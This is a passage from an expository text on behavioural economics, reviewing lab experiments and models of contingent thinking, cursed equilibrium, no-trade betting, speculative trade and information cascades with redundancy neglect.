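Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, removed both differences. They used the problem with seven balls of one colour and three of the other, and the prize was $5. One group cast a single vote in the ordinary way. Another group first read what they would receive if the computers agreed, then chose a colour that would count only if the computers disagreed. They chose before learning anything about the ball or the votes, so their information and incentives were the same as in the ordinary version. In both versions, a wrong vote cost $1.50 on average.

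Niederle and Vespa report that about 15 per cent of people voted correctly with the ordinary wording and 54 per cent with the new one. Risk preferences can't explain the difference, because the gamble was the same. The new wording helped roughly 40 per cent of people, and their mistakes under the ordinary wording fit the definition of a failure of contingent thinking. Another 46 per cent still voted wrongly, so they had some other difficulty.

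The new wording explained when the vote mattered and asked people to imagine being in that situation. To separate these effects, Esponda and Vespa gave another group the explanation but asked for an ordinary vote, and found no significant improvement. This suggests that people can know when their vote matters and still not think about what they should do in that case. But the evidence is thin, because only 71 people took part in this test, which also covered a second problem.

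### Juries of people

Human juries in the laboratory seem to vote more strategically. Suppose a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, each of six jurors has a private clue that is right 70 per cent of the time, and every juror wants the correct verdict. If conviction must be unanimous and all the jurors follow their own clues, the jury will convict a guilty defendant only 12 per cent of the time.

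When a jury of six must be unanimous to convict, a juror's vote matters only if the other five have voted guilty. If they voted according to their clues, those five clues outweigh her one clue of innocence, so she should vote guilty too. But if every juror voted guilty regardless of her clue, the votes would carry no information, and she should follow her own clue. In equilibrium, a juror whose clue points to innocence votes guilty 65 per cent of the time. The jury then convicts 19 per cent of innocent defendants, compared with 7 per cent if four votes are enough and jurors follow their clues. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made this kind of argument against unanimous verdicts in 1998.

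Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the argument with groups of three and six people, using an abstract task in place of a trial. Under the unanimity rule, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own clue pointed the other way, roughly as the theory predicts. The theory predicted the verdicts less accurately. According to an earlier version of the study, *An Experimental Study of Jury Decisions* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000), juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

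Quantal response equilibrium, which allows for errors, could explain both the votes and the verdicts. Errors matter more under unanimity because one mistaken vote to acquit blocks a conviction.

The jurors' votes are weaker evidence of pivotal reasoning than they seem. A juror who votes against her clue may have worked out what the other votes would imply, but she may also have just thought that unanimous convictions are hard to get, or made a mistake. Her best vote depends on how she expects the others to vote, which an observer doesn't know. In Esponda and Vespa's experiments, the computers' rules were public and one vote was always best, so a wrong vote was an error.

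### The sure-thing principle

The argument for voting blue applies the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. If you would prefer one option to another whether or not some event happens, you should prefer it before you know whether the event will happen. Esponda and Vespa use a version in which the two options pay the same if the event doesn't happen, so you should choose as if it were certain to happen. For the committee member, the event is a split vote between the computers.

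The principle also applies to problems in which nobody else is involved. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are yellow or blue in an unknown mixture. People answer two questions about a ball drawn from it:

- Would you rather win $10 if the ball is red or blue, or if it is yellow or blue?
- Would you rather win $10 if it is red, or if it is yellow?

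A blue ball pays $10 in the first question and nothing in the second, whatever the person chooses. If the ball is not blue, both questions offer the same choice between red and yellow. Someone who ignores the blue balls should therefore pick red both times or yellow both times. In Esponda and Vespa's experiment, 51 per cent of people chose the bet on yellow or blue in the first question and the bet on red in the second. Another 7 per cent were inconsistent in the opposite direction.

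Economists usually explain the common pattern by ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds. People who choose this way always know their chance of winning, because 30 balls are red and 60 are yellow or blue.

Esponda and Vespa reworded the questions as they had reworded the vote. For the first question, they told people that a blue ball would pay $10 and asked them to choose between red and yellow in case it was not blue. Niederle and Vespa report that 42 per cent of participants violated the sure-thing principle in this problem, meaning their choice depended on the wording. The inconsistency between the two questions also fell by about half. As with the vote, just explaining when the choice mattered did not help significantly.

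If people simply disliked unknown odds, the new wording should not have mattered, since the odds were the same. But a person could understand both versions and still care about what happens if the ball is blue. Niederle and Vespa acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether participants want to follow the principle. *The Sure Thing* argues that it is not a principle of logic and can fail.

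Rewording a problem doesn't always make people more consistent. Another of Esponda and Vespa's problems was a version of Maurice Allais's paradox with imaginary prizes of $100 million and $500 million. With the ordinary wording, about 19 per cent of people chose inconsistently. The new wording made some of them consistent but made about as many others inconsistent. Across the study's five problems, 20 to 70 per cent of people answered differently when the wording changed.

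Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, studied a similar difficulty in individual judgments. People should reach the same belief whether they receive a piece of information or only imagine receiving it. The researchers separated the effect of imagining a single piece of information from that of comparing several possible ones. In a later version, they point to people's tendency to treat hypothetical information as less informative.

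### Learning from what has happened

Cursed equilibrium cannot explain why seeing the votes helps. It treats a game as a choice among complete plans, so it predicts the same vote whether the voter sees a split or only plans for one. In the problem with seven red balls, a voter with cursedness χ votes blue in both cases if χ is below 5/7 and red if it is above. Eyster and Rabin had suspected this was wrong, and wrote that players would probably be less cursed about actions they had seen.

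Cohen and Li's sequential cursed equilibrium incorporates this difference. At each decision, a player considers only the ways the game could have reached that point. Within those cases, she knows how often the others take each action but neglects how their actions depend on what they know. A blind voter has seen nothing, so she makes the cursed calculation and votes red. A voter who has seen a split considers only the cases in which the computers disagree. The ball is blue in all of them, so she votes blue.

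In Cohen and Li's theory, a person can make a plan and then regret it as soon as it works. Suppose that a third of clubs are bad and only bad clubs will admit Groucho. A bad club is worth −2 to him and a good one 2. He knows that a third of clubs will admit him, but does not connect this with their quality. He expects to gain 1/3 × (2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 2) = 2/9 by applying, so he applies. Once a club accepts him, he realises that it must be bad and pays to resign.

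Cohen and Li present the theory as a description of how people respond, not of beliefs they would defend if asked. They also concede that it leaves out learning. A Groucho who has just resigned from one club might hesitate to apply to the next, but the theory predicts that he would. The lack of learning fits the people who went back to voting red after 90 rounds of seeing the votes, but not the blind voters who improved with feedback.

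Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2025), in *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, extended cursedness to sequential games differently. Their players learn too little even from actions they have seen. After each one,

new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × correct belief.

A voter who sees a split raises her estimate that the ball is blue from 0.3 to 1 − 0.7χ. She votes blue if this is above one half, which again requires χ below 5/7. The theory therefore predicts that seeing the votes makes no difference to how she votes, contrary to the experiment. But it can account for the quarter of people who still voted wrongly after a split. Cohen and Li's theory cannot, because in it players, however cursed, draw correct conclusions from past actions.

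*A Comparison of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium and Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) identifies games that could distinguish the theories. In one, a ruler who is equally likely to be strong or weak can threaten a rival, who then concedes or escalates. If the rival escalates, a strong ruler attacks and a weak one backs down. The rival loses 1 by conceding, loses 2 if the ruler attacks, and gains 1 if the ruler backs down. If both reason correctly, a weak ruler bluffs half the time and the rival escalates half the time.

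In Fong and colleagues' theory, a fully cursed rival learns nothing from a ruler's threat and thinks a strong ruler is as likely to back down as a weak one. He always escalates, so weak rulers never bluff, and he always ends up at war with a strong one. In Cohen and Li's theory, a fully cursed rival correctly judges how likely a threatening ruler is to be strong, but still doesn't connect strength with attacking. He escalates half the time, and weak rulers bluff about 19 per cent of the time.

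In Cohen and Li's theory, a player who sends another a message may fail to recognise that the message is public, and so believe that the receiver will react the same way whichever message he sends. In Fong and colleagues' theory, players understand that everyone sees public actions.

### How far an inference travels

*Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* locates the difficulty in the length of the reasoning and in where it starts. The model represents a problem as a chain of causes. For the committee vote, the chain is

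ball → second computer's vote → committee's choice ← your vote.

The voter can reason up to two links in either direction from anything she knows, but she cannot reason onward from something she has only imagined. Before the vote, she knows only how she will vote. The committee's choice is one link from her vote, the computer's vote is two links away, and the ball is three. She therefore keeps her original belief that the ball is red with 70 per cent probability, and makes the same mistake as the cursed voter. If she sees the computer's vote, the ball is only one link away and she answers correctly.

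Unlike the two cursed theories, this model also applies to puzzles without an opponent, and it predicts that some true information will help people more than other information. Suppose there are three hidden numbers, where A and B add up to 10 and B and C add up to 12. Someone who learns that B is 4 can find A and C in one step each. Learning that A is 6 is just as informative to a perfect reasoner, but finding C then requires working out B first, so the model predicts that people will do better when they learn B. The paper proposes experiments with number puzzles of this kind.

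The model's flexibility makes it harder to test. The analyst chooses which links a person can follow and the order in which the person considers the unknowns, and different choices can give different predictions for the same problem.

Both this model and Cohen and Li's theory have trouble explaining the result of the reworded vote, because each distinguishes what people have observed from what they have not. People who chose a colour for the case of a split had observed nothing, yet their success rate rose from 15 to 54 per cent. Either theory could explain this by treating an event that people are told to suppose as one they have observed. It would then need to explain why telling people that only a split mattered, without asking them to choose for that case, had so little effect.

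## Betting and trading against better-informed people

A bet takes place only when somebody else accepts it, just as a committee member's vote affects the outcome only when the others are split. If other people bet only when they expect to win, their willingness to bet with you is a sign that your chances are worse than they look. Bettors on both sides who allow for this should refuse many bets that look attractive.

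### How a bet unravels

Doron Sonsino, Ido Erev and Sharon Gilat introduced a game in 2002 that shows how this works. A computer draws one of four states, A to D, with equal chance. Ruth learns only whether the state is in the first half of the list or the second. Sam learns whether it is A, D or one of the two in the middle. Each then decides whether to bet. If either refuses, both get 1. If both bet, one pays the other:

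| State | Ruth gets | Sam gets | Ruth knows it is | Sam knows it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | −32 | A or B | A |
| B | −28 | 28 | A or B | B or C |
| C | 20 | −20 | C or D | B or C |
| D | −16 | 16 | C or D | D |

If Ruth and Sam consider only their own information, both should bet unless Sam knows the state is A. Ruth's average payoff from betting is 2, whichever half she learns about. Sam's is 4 when he knows the state is B or C, and he is certain to get 16 in D. All of these payoffs are more than 1.

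But because Sam refuses in A, when Ruth knows the state is A or B, the bet can go ahead only in B, where she loses 28, so she should refuse. When Sam knows the state is B or C, he can then expect her to accept only in C, where he loses 20, so he should refuse too. When Ruth knows the state is C or D, the bet can therefore go ahead only in D, where she loses 16, so she should refuse again. Sam would still like to bet in D, but Ruth won't accept.

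In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey, and separately Jean Tirole, proved general versions of this result, known as no-trade theorems. If traders are rational, know that the others are too, and started from the same beliefs, private information alone never gives them a reason to trade. People can still trade rationally to raise cash or spread their risks, but these motives seem too small to explain how much people trade in real markets. Kenneth French pointed out in 2008 that investors in shares had paid to turn over their combined holdings more than twice in 2007. As a group they could not gain by trading with each other, and they lost the trading costs.

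### How often people bet

In *Strength of dominance and depths of reasoning*, Søvik (2009) had people play this game for 24 rounds. Cohen and Li report that a substantial share of players bet in all three cases where, by the argument, they should refuse. Practice helped in the simplest case, where players knew that the state was A or B, and they bet about half as often in later rounds.

Some of these bets may not have been mistakes. Someone who is sure that the other player will refuse loses nothing by betting, since both get 1 anyway. Søvik therefore ran a second version in which a player whose bet was refused got 0. The same chain of reasoning now rules out every bet, including Sam's in D. Betting in the three cases fell by 20 to 27 percentage points. The penalty also makes betting less attractive to a naive player, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that people reasoned better. If Ruth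 sees no link between Sam's choice and the state, she expects 2 if he accepts and 0 if he refuses, so she should bet only if she thinks he will accept at least half the time.

Cursedness can explain the bets. When the state is A or B, Sam accepts half the time. If Ruth is fully cursed, she knows this but thinks he is as likely to accept in A as in B. She values the bet at half of 2 plus half of 1, or 1.5, and takes it. In Cohen and Li's theory, a player in Ruth's position has to be at least 29/30 cursed before betting becomes the only reasonable choice. The threshold is 7/8 when Sam knows the state is B or C, or Ruth knows it is C or D. Søvik's players bet less often where the threshold was higher.

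Limited depth of reasoning predicts a similar order. In the level-k model, a level-2 Ruth knows that Sam refuses in A, so she refuses when the state is A or B. Sam needs to be at level 3 to refuse when it is B or C, and Ruth needs to be at level 4 to refuse when it is C or D. We therefore can't tell from the betting rates alone whether people failed to connect actions with information or stopped reasoning after a few steps.

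Juan Carrillo and Thomas Palfrey's 2009 compromise game unravels in the same way, though it involves no bet. Two players privately learn how strong they are and choose to fight or compromise. If both compromise, they get equal payments, and if either fights, the stronger player does better. Strong players fight, so only weaker players would compromise, perhaps because they prefer an equal payment to a likely defeat. The strongest of these should therefore fight too, and once they do, the same applies to the next strongest. In equilibrium everybody fights, but Carrillo and Palfrey's subjects frequently compromised.

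### Taking a trade apart

People may make such trades because they neglect other people's information. Magnani (2023) lists two other possible causes in *Why do people violate no-trade theorems*. People may be overconfident, thinking their own information is better than the other person's, or they may be attached to their own signal and give it too much weight.

Magnani and Oprea (2026), in *On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade*, used an exchange experiment to separate the causes. In each pair, one person held a blue asset and the other a red one. A computer picked a colour at random, and the asset of that colour was worth $10 and the other $2. Each person got a clue, right 70 per cent of the time, about which colour had been picked. If both agreed, they swapped assets and each paid a $2 fee. The two assets were equally risky, so attitudes to risk could not explain a swap.

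Suppose you hold the blue asset and your clue points to red. Your asset is worth $4.40 on average and the red one $7.60, so swapping seems to gain you $1.20 after the fee. But the other person has a reason to swap only if their clue points to blue. The two clues then cancel out, each asset is worth $6 on average, and you each lose the $2 fee by swapping.

In this position, 66 per cent of the 250 participants agreed to swap. Given how people actually chose, agreeing lost them roughly 30 cents on average. The same people also made their choices in a version that showed them both clues:

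| Your clue about your asset | Other person's clue about your asset | Agreed to swap |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | Hidden | 66% |
| Bad | Good | 32% |
| Good | Bad | 18% |

When your partner's clue is hidden from you, a sensible partner agrees to swap only if that clue is good for your asset. Showing people a clue that was good for their asset halved the number who wanted to swap, a drop of 34 percentage points, although their partner's agreement should already have told them what the clue was. Magnani and Oprea attribute the drop to people who don't consider what the other person's agreement implies. They estimate that 33 to 54 per cent of people make this error, which makes it the largest cause of trade.

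Because the two cases contain the same information, the gap between 32 and 18 per cent measures participants' attachment to their own clue. A third of the participants also agreed at least once to swap when their own clue favoured keeping the asset, and Magnani and Oprea treat these choices as noise. The causes overlap so much that, by their estimate, removing any one would barely reduce trading while the other two remained.

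Participants might instead have thought, like level-1 bidders in an auction, that their partners chose at random. Magnani and Oprea checked this and found that people who expected their partner to do well on a set of picture puzzles skipped the step just as often. The check is indirect, because someone could expect a partner to be good at puzzles and still expect them to trade at random. Confusion about the rules looks less likely, since people who answered every comprehension question correctly traded at a similar rate, as did those who scored well on the puzzles.

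In an earlier version of the experiment, more than 70 per cent of people traded. The two researchers concluded that overconfidence played an important part, but they had not asked people what they believed. In the new version, they repeated all the choices with clues whose accuracy depended on the person's own puzzle score, from 50 per cent for no right answers to 92 per cent for six. When the two clues conflicted and a person's own clue favoured a swap, 50 per cent agreed to swap, compared with 32 per cent in the original choices.

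Overconfidence does not seem to explain why people favoured their own clue. More people expected to outscore their partner (40 per cent) than expected the reverse (22 per cent), but those who rated themselves above their partner were no more likely than others to favour their own clue. Magnani and Oprea think people pay more attention to a clue they have earned. However, they measured confidence only by a single guess at each score, which may be too rough to reveal a modest effect.

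### Lumping situations together

Magnani and Oprea's participants saw no results between choices, so they could not learn how others traded. Jehiel studies people who have evidence about others' past behaviour, but only as averages. For example, newcomers to a market may hear how often people accept a certain kind of offer, but not what those people knew.

In Jehiel's analogy-based expectation equilibrium, each player sorts the situations that other players can face into groups, called analogy classes. For each class, the player knows how often others take each action on average, weighted by how often each situation arises. The player expects this average in every situation in the class and chooses the best response. The averages match how people really play, but the player wrongly treats each situation as typical of its class.

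The theory's predictions depend on how players group situations into classes. If every situation has its own class, players forecast each other correctly and the result is an ordinary equilibrium. In games where everyone moves at once, a player who groups situations only by what he himself knows behaves like a fully cursed player. Ruth does this when she puts A and B in one class and expects Sam to bet half the time in both.

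Other groupings produce subtler errors. In one of Jehiel's examples, two players may bet on four equally likely scenarios. Both can see how much each scenario would pay. Each knows only that the true scenario is one of a particular two, and they may know different pairs. Half of the stakes are tiny, and the rest are spread evenly between, say, a one-dollar loss and a one-dollar gain. Players have learned from past games how often people bet when betting would have won them money, and how often they bet when it would have lost them money. In equilibrium, these rates are about 64 and 14 per cent.

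Suppose a bet would win you 90 cents in one scenario and lose you 10 in the other. You expect the other player to accept 14 per cent of the time in the scenario where he loses and 64 per cent of the time in the one where he wins. Weighted by those rates, your gain is 12.6 cents and your loss is 6.4, so you bet. But he uses the same averages, so he will risk 90 cents only for a possible gain of more than four dollars, and no stake is that large. Your bet can therefore go ahead only in the scenario where you lose 10 cents. The 14 per cent average is too high for a 90-cent risk because the people who made losing bets in the past had mostly risked tiny sums.

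You lost even though you took the other player's agreement as somewhat bad news, which a fully cursed player would not have done. The betting disappears if all the stakes are tiny or if none are. It also becomes rarer as the players' information overlaps more, and stops if they always know the same pair.

Jehiel, Steffen Huck and Tom Rutter tested the idea in 2011 with two games that people played equally often. Some participants learned how their opponents had played in each game, and others got only a combined figure for both. Play was broadly in line with the theory. The games had no private information, so the results show that people rely on averages when they have nothing better, but not that relying on them causes speculative trade. The analyst must also choose the analogy classes, and Jehiel says only that the setting should guide the choice.

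### Disagreement or neglect

People may also trade because they disagreed before they got any news. *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* (Eyster, Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin, 2026) shows how to tell them from people who neglect each other's information. Suppose that Olga has always thought more highly of a company than Paul has, and that both draw the right conclusions from each other's offers. Each receives some private news, and Olga buys Paul's shares. If their news had been swapped, she might still have bought from him, but he would not have bought from her, provided that the original trades had made full use of their disagreement.

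When traders neglect each other's information, whoever gets the good news wants to buy, so swapping the news can turn the buyer into the seller. An experimenter who controls the news could look for this reversal. It couldn't appear in Magnani and Oprea's exchange, because each person there could only give up the asset they already held.

Eyster and his co-authors also propose a version of cursed rationalizability for trades between two people. Cohen and Li report that it makes the same predictions as their own theory in nearly all trading games, if players at first think the other person might do anything. Unlike Jehiel's theory, both theories can apply to a person's first trade.

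### Trading at a market price

When many people trade, the price reflects what they know. In *No-Trade in the Laboratory*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2008) gave subjects clues about an asset's value and let them name the prices at which they would buy and sell. Theory predicted no trade when people could gain only at someone else's expense. The subjects traded at first, then traded less as they saw what happened in the market. They learned better than bidders in common-value auctions, who often kept overpaying despite feedback. In another trading experiment, Carrillo and Palfrey (2011) found that how often people traded depended on whether they used an auction or a posted price.

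Investors often place orders before they know the price. Someone who offers to buy shares at up to $50 should consider what a price of $50 would imply about other people's information. In 2021 Kathleen Ngangoué and Georg Weizsäcker found that traders who had to commit in this way neglected what they could infer from the price, while traders who saw the price first used that information. Committee voters likewise neglected the information in other people's votes when they voted before seeing them, but used it when they voted afterwards.

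Eyster, Rabin and Vayanos (2019), in *Financial Markets Where Traders Neglect the Informational Content of Prices*, model a market of "cursed" traders, who don't fully account for what prices reveal about other traders' information. Cursed traders trade more than rational ones. Adding some rational traders can increase trading further, because they profit from the distortions that the cursed traders cause.

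In the model, each cursed trader also trades more as the market grows. This is partly because one person's estimate tends to be further from the average of a hundred estimates than from the average of two, since their own estimate makes up half of the smaller group. A cursed trader sees this gap between the price and their own estimate as a chance to make money.

Unlike cursed traders, some traders learn from prices but think other people's information is poorer than their own. Their speculative trading can disappear in a large market, because a price that averages enough poor information becomes reliable. Publishing everyone's private information increases trading among these traders, but reduces it among cursed traders if they also have moderate other reasons to trade. These results come from a model, but researchers can use them to separate neglect from overconfidence in markets where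 they can't ask people what they believe.

### How much will the other person know?

The experiments so far fixed how much each player could know. In many real deals, people decide how hard to look into the facts, so a careful buyer should also consider how hard the seller has looked. Spurlino (2026), in *Rationally inattentive and strategically (Un)sophisticated*, studied this with a deal between a red and a blue player. The deal is equally likely to be red or blue. A red deal is good for the red player and bad for the blue one, and a blue deal is the reverse. If either player rejects the deal, both get a fixed amount, which is less than a deal pays on average.

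If neither player can find out the colour, both should accept. If one player knows the colour for certain, that player accepts only deals that are bad for the other, so the other should never accept. Spurlino let players learn the colour by paying attention to a task, which was made easy or hard for each player separately. A player whose opponent had the easy task should have concentrated on spotting and rejecting bad deals.

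The players played many rounds under all four combinations of easy and hard tasks, without seeing results. The vast majority behaved the same way whether their opponent's task was easy or hard. They treated the deal as a one-person problem, and Spurlino concludes that they had inaccurate or very uncertain beliefs about what their opponents would find out.

To test this, he had other people play against a computer that followed a rule they could see and that matched the average behaviour of the earlier players. They adjusted significantly, and put more effort into rejecting bad deals when the computer imitated players with the easy task. This supports the belief-based explanation, unlike the persistent overbidding in Ivanov, Levin and Niederle's auction. However, the rule stated how often the computer accepted good and bad deals, which also made it easier to infer what its acceptance meant,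 and this may explain some of the improvement.

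## Following earlier choosers

In an auction or a bet, other people's willingness to deal with you is often bad news, because they may gain what you lose. People trying to find out the same fact have no such conflict, so their earlier choices are useful evidence. A visitor to an unfamiliar town can learn something from which of two restaurants is full. But some of the diners may have chosen it because it was already filling up, so the crowd may be weaker evidence than its size suggests. The visitor can err by learning too little from the crowd or by counting the same information many times.

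### How a cascade starts

Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published theories of this kind of imitation in 1992. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the idea in 1997 using two urns. Urn A holds two amber balls and one blue, and urn B holds two blue and one amber. The experimenter secretly picks one of the urns with equal probability. Participants take turns to draw a ball from it, look at it privately, put it back and guess aloud which urn it came from. They hear the earlier guesses but do not see the earlier balls, and they earn money for a correct guess.

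An amber ball is twice as likely to come from A as from B, so it doubles the odds in favour of A, while a blue ball halves them. The odds start even, so the first person guesses the urn that matches their ball. If the second person draws the same colour, they make the same guess. If they draw the other colour, the odds are even again, and we can assume they guess the urn that matches their own ball.

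Suppose the first two people guess A. The third person can infer two amber balls, which make the odds 4 to 1 for A. If her own ball is blue, the odds fall to 2 to 1, and she should still guess A. (If the second person tosses a coin when the odds are even, she learns less from his guess, but the odds for A are still 5 to 4 after she draws a blue ball.) She guesses A whatever she draws, so the fourth person learns nothing from her guess. He faces the same odds of 4 to 1 and should also guess A whatever he draws. The same is true of everyone after him, so even a hundred guesses of A would be evidence of only two amber balls. Economists call this an information cascade.

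Cascades can start on the wrong urn. If the urn is B, the first two people both draw amber one time in nine and both draw blue four times in nine. Otherwise their guesses cancel out and the next two people start over. A cascade is therefore wrong one time in five, no matter how many people are in line. If people announced the colors they drew instead of their guesses, a hundred draws would almost certainly identify the urn.

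Anderson and Holt reported that their data fitted this theory very well. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, ran an experiment to test whether people in cascades were reasoning this way. They found little support for it, and the rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better.

### Too slow to follow

A person who follows her own signal may have good reason to if earlier guessers made mistakes. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, allowed for this by pooling data from 13 experiments and estimating the best choice from how people had actually played. For people who had heard the same guesses and held the same signal, he estimated how often that signal was wrong. If it was wrong more than half the time, they should have guessed against it.

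In those situations, most choices were mistakes. The average person contradicted their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were more than 2 to 1, although any odds above even should have been enough. According to an earlier version of the paper (Weizsäcker 2008), people earned 53 per cent of what was possible in these situations, only slightly more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

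Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a flaw in Weizsäcker's measure. The experimenters had told participants how reliable their signals were, but Weizsäcker's method used how often the signals happened to be right in each sample, which adds chance errors. In four of the treatments, it implied that the first person in the queue should contradict their own signal, which can't be right.

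To show how much this mattered, they simulated players who judged the odds correctly but sometimes chose the worse option. When following others was the better choice, one set of these players did so 88 per cent of the time. Weizsäcker's method put the figure at 61 per cent, which would have made them look biased.

They then recalculated the results with the true reliability of the signals, using 30,683 decisions that came mostly from the same experiments.

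| | Weizsäcker's measure | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one's own signal is wrong at which people contradict it half the time | 68% | 61% |
| Share of right choices when following others was better | 44% | 60% |

After the correction, the error was still present, but it was smaller and cost people less. They earned 87 per cent of the possible amount when they should have followed others, and 93 per cent when they should have followed their own signal. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same three researchers found hardly any bias towards one's own signal. People can therefore learn from earlier choosers moderately well, at least when they face many such decisions in a single setting.

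### Short chains of reasoning

People might cling to their own signal because they underestimate the people ahead of them. Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited Depth of Reasoning and Failure of Cascade Formation in the Laboratory*, studied this by charging a small fee for each signal. In equilibrium, only the first person buys one. If she guesses A, the second person's odds are 2 to 1 for A. An amber ball would strengthen those odds and a blue one would only make them even, so he can't do better than guessing A, and a signal is worth nothing to him. His guess then adds no information, so the third person is in the same position.

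In the experiment, people bought far too many signals. To find out why, Kübler and Weizsäcker estimated how often people made mistakes, how often they thought the people ahead of them did, and how often they thought those people expected mistakes from the ones before them. People's inferences became noisier with each step of reasoning, and their chains of reasoning were short. They overestimated how often the people ahead made mistakes, much as Gonçalves and colleagues' predictors overestimated how often others would choose the smaller of two sums. Someone who distrusts the earlier guesses has a reason to pay for a signal.

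People in the short chains also made the opposite error, learning from those ahead of them without fully allowing for what those people had learned from others. They bought fewer signals as a run of identical guesses grew longer, although in equilibrium a longer run is no better evidence than a short one. This was partly reasonable, because many people in the run had bought signals of their own.

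### Counting one ball sixteen times

Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve herding in rich-information settings*, studied what happens if people treat every earlier choice as if it reflected only the chooser's private information. Economists now call this mistake, and milder versions of it, redundancy neglect. In the card game at the start, Ben made this mistake when he counted Ann's hint twice, once in her own bet and again in Carl's.

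Suppose that the people in the queue announce odds instead of just naming an urn. Each announcement should already include all the earlier evidence, so it is enough to take the previous person's odds and adjust them for your own ball. Naive people instead multiply together all the odds they have heard. The first two people draw amber balls and the next four draw blue:

| Person | Ball | Correct odds | Odds if everyone is naive |
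|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amber | 2 to 1 for A | 2 to 1 for A |
| 2 | Amber | 4 to 1 for A | 4 to 1 for A |
| 3 | Blue | 2 to 1 for A | 4 to 1 for A |
| 4 | Blue | Even | 16 to 1 for A |
| 5 | Blue | 2 to 1 for B | 256 to 1 for A |
| 6 | Blue | 4 to 1 for B | 65,536 to 1 for A |

The naive sixth person counts the first ball 16 times and the fifth ball once, so she is almost certain that the urn is A even though four of the six balls favour B.

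In this example she could notice that no single ball justifies odds of 16 to 1. That warning is often missing outside the laboratory, because some people really do have much better information than others. Eyster and Rabin show that naive people can all settle on the wrong answer and become fully confident in it, even when choices reveal so much that rational people would never settle on it.

Anderson and Holt's queue experiment is poorly suited to detecting this error. After ten guesses of A, a naive person thinks the odds in favor of A are about 1,000 to 1 and a rational person thinks they are 4 to 1, so both guess A.

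### One at a time or four at a time

Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment On Social Mislearning*, therefore designed a task in which naive and rational people would give different answers. A computer simulated 100 coin flips for each of 168 students at University College London and showed each student their number of heads minus tails. The students took turns estimating the sum of their own number and the numbers of everyone who had moved before them. They saw all the earlier estimates but not the numbers behind them. A perfect estimate paid £24, and each point of error cost 25p.

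In half of the sessions, students moved one at a time. The previous entry should already be the total so far, so the rational entry is that plus your own number. In the other sessions, students moved in six groups of four, and simple adding no longer works. In one game, the first group's entries totaled −18 and the second group's −72. All four people in the second group had seen the first group's entries and should have included them, so the −72 contains the first group's numbers four times. Someone in the third group should remove three of those copies by adding 54 to −72, then add their own number to the resulting −18. A naive person adds up everything on the screen and gets −90 before adding their own number.

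The third group in this game had the numbers −4, −8, 6 and −6, and entered −24, −98, −12 and −96. The second and fourth people were naive. The third corrected exactly for the repetition, and the first came within two points of doing so.

Eyster and colleagues call this kind of correction anti-imitation, because a higher entry from the first group should lower your own. It also arises outside the laboratory. Suppose financial analysts read each other's reports every day before writing their own. If yesterday's reports were all very positive, a report today that is only mildly positive is bad news, because its writer had read the others and was still less enthusiastic.

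| | One at a time | Four at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the equilibrium rule, from the third turn on | 75% | 16% |
| Added up all earlier entries, from the third turn on | 5% | 23% |
| Average earnings | £18.25 | £14.93 |
| Earnings from entering only one's own number | £16.99 | £18.32 |

When students moved four at a time, 35 per cent of those in the third group corrected for the repetition, but only about 10 per cent of those in later groups did, since the arithmetic became harder. Errors also accumulated. The right answer in the last group was usually between 10 and 70 points from zero, but the average entry was more than 600 points away. On average, students would have earned more if they had not seen other students' entries.

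A few careful players couldn't make up for the errors of others. In the game above, the right answers for the last group were between −30 and −2, but one student who applied the equilibrium rule perfectly entered −2,046, the worst entry of all. The rule assumes that everyone earlier has applied it too, and most of them had not.

Failing to subtract may not always be a mistake, because adding up all the entries is the right response if you think the second group ignored the first and entered only their own numbers. A level-2 player in the level-k model believes exactly this, so these data alone can't show whether naive students misjudged the people before them or just did not think about where the entries came from. The level-k model fits other results poorly, though. When students moved one at a time, three quarters of them added their own number to the last entry, which late in the game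 would require more than 20 levels of reasoning under the model. This rule is easy to follow, and the students probably used it without working through any levels.

### Slow to join, then too sure

People in the urn experiments gave others' choices too little weight, while students in Eyster and colleagues' experiment gave them too much. Part of the difference comes from the tasks. In the urn experiments, a person who follows others may have to guess against the ball she drew. In the adding task, students always used their own number and had little reason to ignore the others. From the third turn on, only 7 per cent of those who moved one at a time and 3 per cent of those who moved four at a time entered just their own number, as a fully cursed player would.

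The same person can make both errors, joining a cascade too late and then becoming far too sure of it. Suppose that everyone in the urn queue gives each earlier guess 40 per cent of the weight of their own ball, but counts every guess. After two guesses of A, someone with a blue ball compares 0.8 with 1 and guesses B, although the odds favour A by 2 to 1. After three guesses of A, she would compare 1.2 with 1 and guess A. From then on, guesses reveal nothing new. The first three guesses revealed three amber balls, so the odds stay at 8 to 1 before a player counts her own ball. After 20 guesses of A, a player would put them at 256 to 1, because she gives the 20 guesses the weight of eight balls.

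Not every experiment finds redundancy neglect. In *Information redundancy neglect versus overconfidence*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2021) had people take turns stating what they thought a good was worth, after seeing a private signal and all the earlier statements. The results fitted a model in which people think their own signal is better than other people's, and did not fit redundancy neglect. Eyster and colleagues found the error to be mild when people moved one at a time, as they did here.

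### Repetition without people

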